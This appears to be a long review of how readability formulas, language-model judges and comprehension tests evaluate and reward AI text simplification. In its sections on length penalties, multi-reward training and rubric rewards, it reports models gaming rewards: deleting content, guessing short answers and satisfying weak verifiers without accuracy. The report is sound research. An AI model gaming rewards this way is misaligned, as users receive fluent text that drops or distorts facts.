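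BERTScore did little better at detecting flawed outputs in the abstract experiment. It was 0.64 for both the imitation-trained model and the ARI model, even though the ARI model's outputs were often unfinished. The two-term versions, which used stock phrases, scored between 0.62 and 0.64. The references were statements that each paper's authors wrote for non-specialists, and they may leave out many of the abstract's details. If the reference leaves out a qualifier, a model that also drops it can't lose much of its score.

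The question-answering check is the most useful of the three for catching omissions that leave the text fluent, but its usefulness depends on which questions are asked. In the statin example, "What can a doctor add if statins don't work well enough?" distinguishes the three versions, but "What is the most common drug for high cholesterol?" does not, because the answer is the same in all three.

Broken text is easier to fix than fluent text that leaves something out. Reading 20 outputs would probably reveal a common stock phrase, which a program could then search for. The usual safeguards also fail to catch fluent omissions, since these don't lower a fluency score and a length limit allows the loss of a single word.

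### Length and meaning penalties

Developers in 2026 have tried to prevent deletion by adding more terms to the reward. *RLDE (2026)* describes a system that edits documents in steps and earns a reward for improving their Flesch Reading Ease, fluency and grammar. It names deleting text to raise readability as a form of reward hacking, the usual term for gaming a reward. The reward therefore includes a penalty for cutting too much:

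Length penalty = max(0, threshold − new length ÷ previous length)

A similar penalty applies when the meaning of the new paragraph is too far from that of the previous one.

Both penalties compare each version only with the one just before it, so small changes can add up without being penalized. If the length threshold is 0.9, an edit that removes 5 percent of a paragraph incurs no penalty, and ten such edits remove about 40 percent of it. Comparing each version with the original, as Laban and colleagues' length rule did, would avoid this.

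A reward can also favour outputs with too much text, as SARI did for Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues. To penalise copying, they took 50 points off the SARI score of any output identical to the original, unless the human version was identical too. A model can avoid this penalty by changing a single word.

### When an easy reward displaces a hard one

Adding a reward for accuracy seems an obvious remedy for missing facts, but it may not be enough. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained two models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The goals were compatible, since short correct solutions existed. The table shows the share of new problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts, and the average length of its responses:

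| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B: solved (%) | Tokens | Qwen3-4B: solved (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 328 | 63.4 | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 13.8 | 9 | 22.0 | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 20.2 | 40 | 21.3 | 9 |
| Only for responses both correct and brief | 14.2 | 9 | 21.9 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 45.3 | 220 | 58.1 | 175 |

With equal weights, both models stopped working through the problems and just guessed. Training reinforced brevity more reliably than correctness because brevity is easier to achieve on every problem.

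Lowering the weight on brevity had a limited effect because GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards within its group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem, all of them wrong, and only one is short. The short attempt scores about 2.6 after the division, whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.01. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added a faulty reward for negative answers. The smaller model eventually gave almost only negative answers at every weight they tried, while a weight of 10 percent did no harm to the larger model.

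The reward that worked gave credit for brevity only when the answer was correct, and gave long correct answers half the reward. Rewarding only answers that were both correct and brief failed because long correct answers earned nothing, so a lucky guess was the easiest way to get any reward. Multiplying the terms of a readability reward, as Laban and colleagues did, could cause the same problem, although their terms are mostly graded and allow for partial success.

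A model can achieve a low reading grade, like brevity, without getting the content right. The same remedy for health answers would reward a low grade only if the answer passed a fact check. But a fact check needs something to compare answers against, and Qiu and colleagues' training questions had no reference answers. The maths results also come from a strict 200-token cut-off, whereas a grade-level reward changes gradually, so a health model might not collapse as suddenly.

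### Checklists as rewards

A written checklist, or rubric, is one way to check facts when a question has no single correct answer. For the statin question, it might require an answer to name the main drug classes and explain when a doctor would add a second drug. A language model called a verifier checks which items an answer satisfies, and the reward depends on the result.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested such rewards on medical and scientific questions. They compared the verifier used in training with three strong models from different families. With a weak verifier, rewards rose greatly during training, but the three strong models didn't confirm the gains. The weak verifier gave credit for meeting only part of a rubric item, for content that the answer only implied, and for loosely related statements. Such a verifier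 might accept "your doctor may add another drug" as naming the other drug classes.

Stronger verifiers reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them, and they couldn't make up for gaps in the rubric. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete and mentioned more of the required items, but they were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A rubric can therefore counter the omissions that a readability reward encourages and still make answers worse, because a model can satisfy "mentions side effects" with an incorrect sentence about them.

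## Checking scores against readers' ratings of ease

A developer who rewards a model for a low FKGL assumes that readers find low-scoring text easier. Researchers test this assumption by asking people to rate how easy texts are to read, then checking how closely a formula's scores correlate with the ratings. On plain language summaries of science, FKGL scores barely correlate with them. Language-model judges (language models prompted to rate a text) usually agree with readers better, but their output depends heavily on the prompt and they have other weaknesses.

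### How to read a correlation

Raters typically score each text from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy), and researchers average the ratings for each text. A correlation coefficient then measures how well the formula's scores match those averages. It runs from 1 for perfect agreement, through 0 for no relationship, to −1 for perfect disagreement. Easy text gets a low FKGL but a high rating, so researchers usually reverse the sign of FKGL first.

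Pearson's coefficient (r) measures how closely the points fall on a straight line when the ratings (x) are plotted against the scores (y). In the equation, x̄ and ȳ are the averages:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Kendall's coefficient (τ, or tau) uses only the order of the texts. It takes every possible pair and counts how often the formula and the raters agree on which text is easier:

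τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose five summaries get these results:

| Summary | Average rating | FKGL |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 11 |
| B | 4.2 | 14 |
| C | 3.8 | 9 |
| D | 3.1 | 13 |
| E | 2.3 | 15 |

FKGL ranks seven of the ten pairs in the same order as the raters and three in the opposite order, so Kendall's coefficient is 0.4. Pearson's is 0.55, and squaring it shows that the formula accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in ratings. Kendall's is usually lower than Pearson's on the same data, so a Kendall of 0.4 in one study isn't necessarily worse than a Pearson of 0.5 in another.

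### Sixty summaries of scientific papers

Cachola and colleagues took their ratings from a dataset that August and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 60 summaries of 10 papers that had been popular on Reddit's science forum. Experts wrote two of the summaries for each paper, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the other four. Crowdworkers rated their reading ease from 1 to 5. Cachola and colleagues compared the average ratings with the scores of eight formulas and five language-model judges:

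| Measure | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (judge) | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 7B (judge) | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral (judge) | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B (judge) | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (judge) | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| FRE | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Gunning Fog | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| FKGL | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Spache | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 | 0.02 |
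| Linsear Write | −0.06 | −0.03 |

FKGL, the measure researchers in this field use most, accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in the ratings. Dale-Chall accounts for 14 percent and the best judge for 31 percent.

Sentence length seems to have been a poor guide to these ratings. FRE gives sentence length less weight relative to syllables than FKGL does, and its correlation with the ratings is nearly twice as high. The two best-performing formulas, Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau, also depend more on the words than on sentence length.

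One of the summaries describes a device that detects acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) from a patient's breath, and explains that ARDS is a very serious lung disease. Raters found the summary fairly easy, with an average score of 4.05 out of 5, and the five judges gave it 4 or 4.5. But its FKGL was 13.9, and six of the eight formulas put it at college level or above. Cachola and colleagues think the formulas penalised the summary for its medical terms, even though it explains those terms.

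The scores suggest that sentence length mattered more than word length. An FKGL of 13.9 and an FRE of 50.2 imply about 31 words per sentence and 1.48 syllables per word. With 20-word sentences, the same vocabulary would have an FKGL of 9.7. The explanation itself can raise the grade, as with the message about aldosteronism. The summary, as printed in the paper, also has no period after its first sentence, so a program would count the first two sentences as one 44-word sentence.

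### How much 60 summaries can show

With so few summaries, the correlations are imprecise. The standard 95 percent confidence intervals are about −0.10 to 0.40 for FKGL, 0.13 to 0.57 for Dale-Chall, and 0.36 to 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats six summaries of the same paper as unrelated.

Llama 3.3 70B's lead over FKGL on Pearson's coefficient was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but its leads over Dale-Chall (p = 0.14) and Coleman-Liau (p = 0.13) were not. It had the best Pearson coefficient of the five judges but only the fourth-best Kendall coefficient, so the study doesn't establish which judge is best.

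The ratings also limit the study. Two-thirds of them were 4 or 5, which left few hard texts for a formula to identify. When Cachola and colleagues reduced the ratings to "easy" and "hard", agreement between raters was moderate, at 0.6, and no measure can predict the part of a rating that comes from an individual rater's taste.

Cachola and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using FKGL for plain language summaries and instead use Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau together with language-model judges. The advice to stop using FKGL has good support, at least for summaries of scientific papers. The team cautions that its results may not apply to texts in other fields, such as clinical notes, or to judging whether schoolbooks suit a particular age.

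### Five datasets with different kinds of labels

Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Reconsidered*, compared more measures on more kinds of text. They tested formulas, simple counts, three trained models and three ways of prompting Llama 3.3 70B as a judge. The table gives Kendall coefficients without their signs:

| Measure | Science summaries | Book and web extracts | GPT-4 explanations | Hand-picked explanations | School science |
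|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three judges | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| FKGL | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| SMOG | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Number of difficult words | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Number of words | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The best judge outperformed the best formula or simple count on all five datasets, by 0.06 to 0.24. The three judges had average ranks of 2.4 to 3.2 among all the measures across the datasets. The best traditional measure, a count of difficult words, had an average rank of 8.6, and FKGL had 11.6.

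Trained models didn't always do well. One built specifically to rate readability had an average rank of 21, below every formula. Belem and colleagues suggest that it gave most texts the same score because all the texts were clear and grammatical.

The formulas performed best on the hand-picked explanations, which answer "why" questions at elementary, high school or graduate level. FKGL and SMOG reached almost 0.6 there and beat two of the three trained models. Judges had their smallest lead on the explanations that GPT-4 wrote for the same three levels. GPT-4 tended to write more for the higher levels, so word count alone predicted readers' labels better than any formula. A developer who tested a formula only on text like this could think it measured difficulty when it actually favored short answers.

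Some of the labels aren't readers' ratings. The school science texts are labelled with the grade of the curriculum they came from, and a science writer prepared the scientific summaries at low, medium or high complexity. The scores for the book and web extracts come from about 111,000 comparisons by 1,100 people. The scientific summaries come from the same 2024 project as Cachola and colleagues' ratings, and both studies used Llama 3.3 70B, so the two studies are not fully independent.

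Belem and colleagues also examined why people chose the levels they did for 90 of the GPT-4 explanations. The most common reason was wording. One reader, for example, objected that "adherence" was too advanced for elementary school. Readers often justified the elementary label by mentioning examples and analogies, and the higher labels by saying that students would meet the topic in high school or college. None of the formulas in the comparison accounts for analogies or for when schools teach a topic.

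### Ratings of simplified sentences

Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues cite two 2021 studies, one of them by Alva-Manchego, Scarton and Specia, as evidence that SARI doesn't correlate well with human judgments of simplified sentences. Reporting SARI beside FKGL therefore doesn't guarantee that either score reflects what readers think.

One of the 14 datasets in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (Grossman and Chen, 2026) consists of 485 pairs of sentences written by simplification systems, with people's choices of the simpler one. The best formula matched those choices 55.7 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. By comparison, FKGL identified the simpler sentence in 72.3 percent of Vajjala and Meurers' pairs from the two editions of Wikipedia. Many of the newer pairs differ by only a word or two, which makes them harder to rank, but developers face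 the same kind of comparison when choosing between two versions of a system.

### Patients at a Mannheim clinic

Maywald and colleagues asked patients themselves. At a urology clinic in Mannheim, Germany, patients spoke with a chatbot based on GPT-4 before seeing their doctor. They could ask about anything relevant to their situation, and heard the answers while reading them on a tablet. Afterwards they filled in a survey. The team scored the transcripts of 231 conversations with three formulas, all of which classified the chatbot's German as difficult. Most patients nevertheless agreed or strongly agreed with all four statements about it:

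| Statement | Agreed (%) |
|---|---|
| I understood the technical information well | 90.5 |
| I understood the content well | 87.9 |
| The chatbot formulated the information clearly | 82.7 |
| The chatbot explained the information well | 70.6 |

The formula scores did not correlate notably with the answers to any of the four statements. Patients whose conversations scored as harder were about as satisfied as the others. Age and education made no clear difference either.

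This evidence is valuable because the raters were real patients asking their own questions, but it doesn't show that the formulas are useless. The formulas measure only the written text, while patients could listen as well as read, and Maywald and colleagues cite a review of 30 studies that found an overall benefit from combining the two. Patients could also steer the conversation towards what interested them, and many had probably read about their condition already, since most were preparing for a planned procedure.

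The chatbot's answers also varied little in FRE. The average was 43, with a standard deviation of 9, so about two-thirds of the conversations would be expected to score between 34 and 52. A correlation shrinks when scores vary little. If FRE correlated with ratings at 0.4 across German texts in general, the expected correlation would be 0.21 among texts whose scores vary half as much, and 0.11 among those whose scores vary a quarter as much. With 231 conversations, a correlation below about 0.13 is too small to distinguish from zero.

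Each patient also rated only one conversation, so differences in how generously patients rate could hide a real relationship between readability scores and ratings. For example, a generous patient may have had a hard conversation and a strict patient an easy one. A study that gave every patient both an easy and a hard answer would avoid this problem.

People can feel that they understand something when they don't. Maywald and colleagues point out that people with little health knowledge can be as confident as those with more, and that people tend to agree with positively worded statements. The study didn't test what patients had learned, so some of the 87.9 percent may have misunderstood the answers without noticing.

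### What language-model judges notice

A language-model judge reads the words in order, so it can account for definitions, examples and assumed knowledge. Cachola and colleagues asked their judges to rate each text from 1 (requires expert background knowledge) to 5 (readable by the general population). They then had Llama 3.3 70B rate the summaries in ten collections and compared its ratings with FKGL scores.

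Both measures ranked summaries for children as the easiest of the ten collections. They disagreed most about computer science abstracts, which FKGL ranked second easiest and Llama ranked hardest. Llama's ranking is more plausible, since researchers wrote those abstracts for other experts. FKGL also gave grade 10 to a medical abstract full of abbreviations such as "GCDC", while Llama gave it 1 out of 5. The abstract spells out GCDC as "glycochenodeoxycholic acid" but doesn't explain what that is. FKGL counts the abbreviation as a short, easy word.

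Llama's reasons for low ratings often mentioned specialist terms and background knowledge, while those for high ratings mentioned explanations for non-experts. Cachola and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama's ratings depend on more than surface features. These reasons are weaker evidence than the correlations, because a model's explanation doesn't necessarily describe how it produced the rating.

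Judges can also react to features that have little to do with difficulty. Belem and colleagues found that their judge penalised numbers and names, such as "The Barber of Seville", when it scored texts out of 100. When the same language model chose among three school levels instead, it reacted more to scientific terms and complicated sentences.

### How much the prompt matters

Cachola and colleagues tried three prompts. With a simple request for a rating, Gemma's Pearson correlation with readers was 0.55. Adding a cell biology society's guidelines for clear writing lowered it to 0.33, below Dale-Chall's. Llama 3.3 70B's correlation varied less, from 0.56 to 0.59. With the simple prompt, the models occasionally tried to calculate FKGL instead of judging the text, so the prompt used for the main results included an instruction not to use readability formulas.

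Grossman and Chen's results show how much a poor prompt can reduce a judge's advantage over formulas. They tested ten open models as judges on texts in six languages. With a plain prompt like those in earlier research, the judges beat the best formula on only 6 of the 14 datasets. The judges averaged 0.595 and the formulas 0.599, although an earlier study of one English dataset had found a clear advantage for GPT-4.

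They then added the definitions of the European language levels to the prompt for the seven datasets whose raters had used that scale. This raised the correlation by an average of 0.125. Most of the gain was in languages other than English, and on two English datasets the definitions made the results slightly worse. They also averaged the judge's likely scores, weighted by probability. If a judge gives a 60 percent probability to a score of 4 and 40 percent to 5, the text gets 4.4 instead of 4. Averaging improved the results on all 14 datasets, partly by breaking ties.

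The best results came from combining the judge with a formula. The researchers put both scores on a common scale and asked the judge how confident it was:

Combined score = c × judge's score + (1 − c) × formula's score

Here c is the judge's stated confidence, between 0.1 and 0.9. These are some of the correlations with human labels:

| Texts | Best formula | Judge, plain prompt | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
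| Medical sentences | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| News for English learners | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| French sentences | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The medical result is encouraging for anyone who grades patient materials, but it comes from one dataset whose sentences average 25 words. The combination beat the best formula on every dataset, which suggests that the formulas contain information the judges' scores don't capture. Few researchers have switched to prompted language models, though. Grossman and Chen found five papers from 2025 that used them and 337 that used readability formulas.

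Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, tested how well five newer open models assign texts to school or language levels. Removing the level definitions from the prompt again lowered the correlations, for one model from 0.60 to 0.47. Models trained to reason before answering did better when allowed to reason, but asking other models to explain their reasoning first barely helped.

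Thieffry and Martinc's best judge beat every formula on Slovenian schoolbooks (0.75 against 0.44) and on English articles for different ages (0.72 against 0.65). It lost to average sentence length on two collections of news that people had rewritten at several levels. On one of them, Newsela, sentence length scored 0.95 and the judge 0.79. Thieffry and Martinc warn against giving this result much weight, because Newsela's editors shorten sentences to make an article easier, so sentence length partly measures what the editors did.

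The judges were also less repeatable than a formula. When Thieffry and Martinc ran their best judge twice on the same 567 texts, with randomness turned off but on different hardware and settings, 23 percent of its answers changed. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, cites an experiment in which two small judges did give highly repeatable scores, but those scores correlated only weakly with human ratings.

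### Ratings compared with eye movements

Readers give their opinion of a text's ease after reading it. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) instead used eye movements to measure how easily people read during the reading itself. The data came from 638 adults, 278 of them non-native speakers of English, who read paragraphs from *Guardian* articles. Each person read some paragraphs in the original and others in a version that language teachers had simplified. About 106 people read each version.

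Native speakers spent 12 milliseconds less per word on the simplified versions, and other readers spent 32 milliseconds less. The researchers then asked whether the change in a measure's score predicted how much easier a particular paragraph or sentence had become. Because both versions have nearly the same content, this is close to the question a developer of simplification systems faces.

The formulas, two commercial systems and six language-model judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all predicted the improvement poorly. Newer methods did no better than old ones. Among the formulas, Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau predicted it best, as they did in Cachola and colleagues' study. Simple word properties such as length and frequency usually did at least as well as the best readability measures. The best predictor overall was surprisal, which is higher when a language model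 assigns a word a lower probability given the words before it.

When the researchers compared different texts instead of two versions of the same text, most of the measures matched readers' ratings more closely, especially the formulas, apparently because they were picking up differences in topic. The correlations in the other studies mostly come from comparing different texts, so they may overstate how well a measure detects whether a rewrite helped.

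These results are consistent with the judges' success at predicting ratings, because a definition of ARDS may take a reader extra time and still make the summary seem easier. The experiment used news articles and fairly mild simplifications, which cut average sentence length only from 20.8 words to 16.9. Larger changes might be easier to predict.

### Judges as training rewards

Language-model judges already help train simplification systems. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) describes a method in which a judge compares several simplified versions of a text and selects a preferred and a rejected one as training data. The judge's guidelines give more credit for replacing a hard word than for replacing one that was already simple. FKGL can't distinguish between the two unless the new word is shorter.

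A judge might also penalise stray periods, since it can detect the broken sentences they leave. Very short text didn't automatically get high ratings in Cachola and colleagues' study, where Llama 3.3 70B gave one-sentence summaries of computer science papers an average of 1.86 out of 5, compared with 1.31 for full abstracts in the same field. However, those summaries came from a fixed dataset. None of these studies trained a model to raise a readability judge's score and then asked readers whether the text had become easier, so they can't show how reliable such a judge would be under training.

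In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) found a possible weakness when they used Cachola and colleagues' prompts to have six language models rate abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, from 1987 to 2024. The average FRE fell from about 24 to 13, and scores from all the other formulas also indicated that the abstracts had become harder. The language models rated them as about equally readable until 2022 and easier after that, when AI writing assistants became common.

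Rangarajan and Krishnan conclude that the judges favour these assistants' surface fluency. If so, a model trained on a judge's ratings could learn to sound fluent without explaining anything. But the study had no human ratings of the abstracts, so the judges' ratings may reflect a real improvement that the formulas missed. Cachola and colleagues interpreted the same kind of disagreement as evidence in the judges' favour. The dental study cites research in which judges preferred their own writing and text familiar to them. A judge from the same family as the model in training could therefore reward it for writing as it already does.

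Coarse ratings are a more practical problem. If a judge gives every version of an answer a 4, none is above the average, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. A finer scale may not help. Belem and colleagues' judge used a 100-point scale, but 81 percent of its scores on school science texts fell on three values. Averaging over the judge's likely scores, as Grossman and Chen did, would separate more of the versions. Judges also cost far more to run than formulas, which Belem and colleagues mention as an obstacle to using judges as rewards.

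Even a judge that predicted readers' ratings perfectly would be an unsafe reward on its own. Cachola and colleagues' prompts give the judge only the summary, so it can't detect what the summary left out. The instruction "Take one tablet daily to reduce the risk of blood clots" is easy to read, and a good judge should rate it that way, even though the original also warned about bleeding and ibuprofen. To catch the omission, the judge would need the original text and a separate instruction to check for missing information.

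## Testing whether readers understand the text

A comprehension test checks readers' answers to questions about a text, so it can reveal misunderstandings that a readability formula or a rating of ease cannot. Researchers seldom run such tests. *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (2024) notes that recent evaluations of simplification systems with human participants mostly used rating scales, and less often used multiple-choice questions or asked people what they remembered.

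### How to run a comprehension test

In the basic design, researchers randomly assign people to read the original or the simplified text and ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups similar in reading skill and background. Researchers can also give each person both kinds of text if they vary the order. *ReLay* (2026) tested all 50 participants on human-written summaries before interactive AI ones, so practice could explain part of any improvement.

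The questions should come from the original text, and the person who writes them shouldn't see the simplified version. If the simplified anticoagulant instructions leave out the safety warnings, questions based on them could cover only the dose and the drug's purpose, and readers of both versions would do well. A question writer working from the original would also ask which painkiller to avoid, and readers of the simplified version couldn't answer.

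Readers can answer questions with the text in view or from memory. The choice should match how people will use the text. A patient can check a leaflet at home but has to remember its advice in a pharmacy. If a long text stays in view, the test may measure how well people search it, as Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) found in a pilot reported in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*.

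Ordinary multiple-choice questions can hide omissions in a simplified text, because with five options, a reader who never saw the relevant fact will still guess correctly one time in five. *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (Agrawal and Carpuat, 2023) therefore lets readers mark a question as unanswerable, so that missing information can be reported separately from wrong answers. Giving the questions to some people without the text is also useful, because it shows whether general knowledge is enough to answer them.

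Open questions demand more of readers but are harder to score. Guidroz and colleagues dropped them because paid survey participants wrote very short answers. *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024) used one to compare people who had read simple texts written by GPT with people who had read complex texts from the journal *PNAS*. Language models graded the first group's summaries of the science as more accurate, but the models may have given higher grades for the plainer wording that readers picked up from the simple texts.

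Studies need many readers to detect small gains in comprehension. The margins of error in Guidroz and colleagues' trial imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. With that much variation, a study needs more than 550 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point gain, and about 55 in each group for the same chance of detecting a 13-point gain.

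### Google's trial with 31 texts

Guidroz and colleagues work at Google, and their system used Gemini 1.5 Flash to simplify text. They didn't train the model on a reward. Instead, another Gemini model repeatedly rewrote the prompt, and the team kept the prompts with the best scores:

Prompt score = average ease rating − average error score

A language-model judge rated ease from 1 to 10. The team had refined the judge's instructions using people's ratings of 129 pairs of texts. They avoided FKGL because changes in FKGL scores were a poor match for people's ratings of ease.

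For the error score, another model split the original into separate claims, looked for each one in the simplified text, and checked for added claims. A missing claim added 2 points, a lost detail 1, and a false addition 4. The program divided the total by 10, so a missing claim lowered the prompt score by 0.2, and one extra point of ease could make up for five missing claims. The team chose these weights by judgement, which is a good reason to test the result on readers. They stopped after 824 rounds, when the scores had levelled off.

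The trial used 31 excerpts in six subject areas, and each excerpt had two multiple-choice questions with five options. The paper reports 4,563 participants, although its tables add up to 4,813. The trial excluded people who had studied the subject they would read about. Participants saw the original, the simplified version or both, and answered either with the text in view or from memory.

With the text in view, readers of the originals answered 44.3 percent of questions correctly and readers of the simplified versions 48.2 percent. The gain was 3.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.3. Answering from memory lowered scores by up to about 9 points, but the gain was still about 4. It varied greatly by subject:

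| Subject | Gain in correct answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers from PubMed | 14.6 |
| Finance | 5.5 |
| Aerospace and computer science | 3.8 |
| Law | 3.5 |
| All six subjects | 3.9 |

The paper's text gives no figures for the other two subjects, biology and literature with philosophy. The overall gain was 3.9 points, so those two must have averaged a loss of about 2 points, which is small enough to be chance. Without the biomedical papers, the average gain was about 1.8 points. Guidroz and colleagues describe the gains in finance, law and aerospace as significant, but they are hard to distinguish from chance. The margin of error for the biomedical papers was about 6 points either way, and the other subjects had similar numbers of readers, so their margins should be similar.

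Readers of the simplified texts felt more confident in their answers and found the task easier. Confidence rose significantly even in biology and in literature and philosophy, where comprehension apparently didn't improve. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension.

They also print the three passages whose questions showed the largest gains. Hand counts of their words and syllables give these approximate grades:

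| Passage | Words | FKGL | Gain on the question (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disease that combines lung scarring and emphysema | 90 → 115 | 19 → 10 | 38 |
| Cells of the liver | 93 → 137 | 19 → 14 | 28 |
| Semaglutide and alcohol in rats and mice | 89 → 111 | 20 → 16 | 28 |

All three passages got longer, mostly because Gemini added explanations, for example that emphysema damages the air sacs in the lungs. The average sentence in the liver passage grew from about 19 words to 23. None of the rewrites comes close to the sixth-grade standard, so a developer who selected outputs by that standard would have rejected all three.

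The trial shows that a system refined for both ease and fidelity can improve comprehension, mainly of texts that few people understood in their original form. It doesn't show that the fidelity score was responsible for the improvement, because no group read text from a system refined for ease alone or for a low FKGL. Some questions got harder after simplification, and Guidroz and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was due to chance or to a distortion in the text.

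### Trials that measured the feeling of understanding

Two recent medical trials asked readers only whether they felt they understood. In Stephan (2025), *Improving Patient Communication by Simplifying AI-Generated Dental Radiology Reports With ChatGPT*, 300 patients at a German hospital each read one of three versions of a dental X-ray report, all written by ChatGPT and two of them simplified. The patients then answered 11 questions about the report's clarity, tone and usefulness, but none of the questions tested whether they knew what the X-ray had found.

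Stephan concludes that simplification significantly improved comprehension, but the data can support only a claim about how patients felt, and even that depends on which end of the scale means agreement. For the statement "I was able to understand the findings of the radiology report without additional help", the average was 3.1 for the original and 1.5 for the simplest version. The paper treats lower numbers as better, yet says that 1 means "do not agree at all" and 5 means "fully agree". If that description is correct, patients found the original easier to understand. It is probably reversed, since 1 is also the best mark in German schools.

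If lower numbers do mean agreement, FRE badly understated the difference patients felt. It averaged 51.1 for the original reports and 56.4 for the simplest ones, while the average length rose from 201 to 306 words. The trial used only one report in each version, so some of the difference in ratings could come from those particular texts.

Seo, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, ran two experiments in Korea with 500 people each. Participants read about software for treating insomnia or nicotine dependence, either in the manufacturer's words or as simplified by GPT-4o. They rated their own understanding from 0 to 4 before and after reading:

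| Text | Insomnia | Nicotine dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's version | 1.34 → 1.38 | 1.32 → 1.35 |
| Simplified version | 1.29 → 1.61 | 1.30 → 1.55 |

The simplified versions produced larger gains, but their readers still rated their understanding below the middle of the scale. Seo and colleagues state that they included no knowledge test. Formatting may account for some of the improvement, because the simplified versions had clearer paragraphs and emphasised key points, while the originals were plain text.

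### Questions that readers could no longer answer

Agrawal and Carpuat tested whether simplified texts preserved the facts. They used 60 paragraphs from *Guardian* articles, each with three questions and in 11 versions: the original, a human simplification and the output of nine systems. They recruited 112 native English speakers, and one person answered each question for each version. Because these readers could understand the originals, a drop in correct answers would suggest a problem with the rewrite.

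The systems are now mainly of historical interest, but the results show why omissions and errors need separate scores. Here are six of the versions:

| Version | FKGL | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Marked unanswerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.5 | 78.3 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| Human simplification | 7.4 | 77.2 | 8.3 | 14.4 |
| MUSS, trained on paired texts | 7.0 | 76.1 | 10.0 | 13.9 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 10.5 | 74.4 | 10.6 | 15.0 |
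| ControlSup, aiming for grade 5 | 6.8 | 67.8 | 15.0 | 17.2 |
| Keep it Simple | 9.1 | 20.5 | 15.0 | 64.4 |

Agrawal and Carpuat emphasise that readers marked at least 14 percent of questions unanswerable even when they read the output of the best system, MUSS. But readers of the original and of the human simplification marked about as many unanswerable, because some questions required difficult inferences, so the 14 percent doesn't measure how much information MUSS lost.

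A fairer comparison uses only the questions that readers of both human-written versions considered answerable. Readers of the best system's text still considered about 8 percent of those unanswerable. Differences between readers may explain some of that, since two people given the same question and text agreed only moderately (0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The result is much clearer for Keep it Simple, the model that Laban and colleagues trained with a reward based partly on FKGL. Its versions averaged 74 words, compared with 137 for the originals, and Agrawal and Carpuat found both deletions and invented content in them. The average length was 54 percent of the original, below the 60 percent minimum in the model's training reward. Neither that minimum nor the reward's measure of preserved content prevented the loss of facts from these articles.

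Across the nine systems, FKGL had almost no correlation with correct answers (0.13), and the positive sign means that systems with harder text tended to do slightly better. SARI's correlation was 0.73. Neither figure is precise with so few systems, but a developer choosing by FKGL would have preferred ControlSup to ChatGPT, even though readers got more answers right with ChatGPT.

### Simulated readers

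Testing every draft on people is slow, so some developers use language models to simulate readers. *No Reader Left Behind* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) prompts models to act as a fourth-grader with a vocabulary of about 3,000 words, an adult who isn't a native speaker, and a person with an attention deficit. Each simulated reader lists unknown terms, missing context and confusing sentences. Another model ranks these problems by how many simulated readers reported them, and other models revise the summary.

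Two rounds of revision with GPT-4o lowered the average FKGL of biomedical summaries from 17.7 to 10.9, and an automatic measure of factual consistency improved. Part of the drop comes from the instructions, which had two of the simulated readers flag any sentence longer than 15 words. The program also used the Automated Readability Index to break ties between complaints.

A published example suggests that the simulated fourth-grader's feedback may achieve little. The simulated child didn't know the term "non-productive U1-70K mRNA isoforms", so the system changed it to "non-useful U1-70K mRNA forms". A child who didn't understand the first term is unlikely to understand the second, though this was only the first of two rounds.

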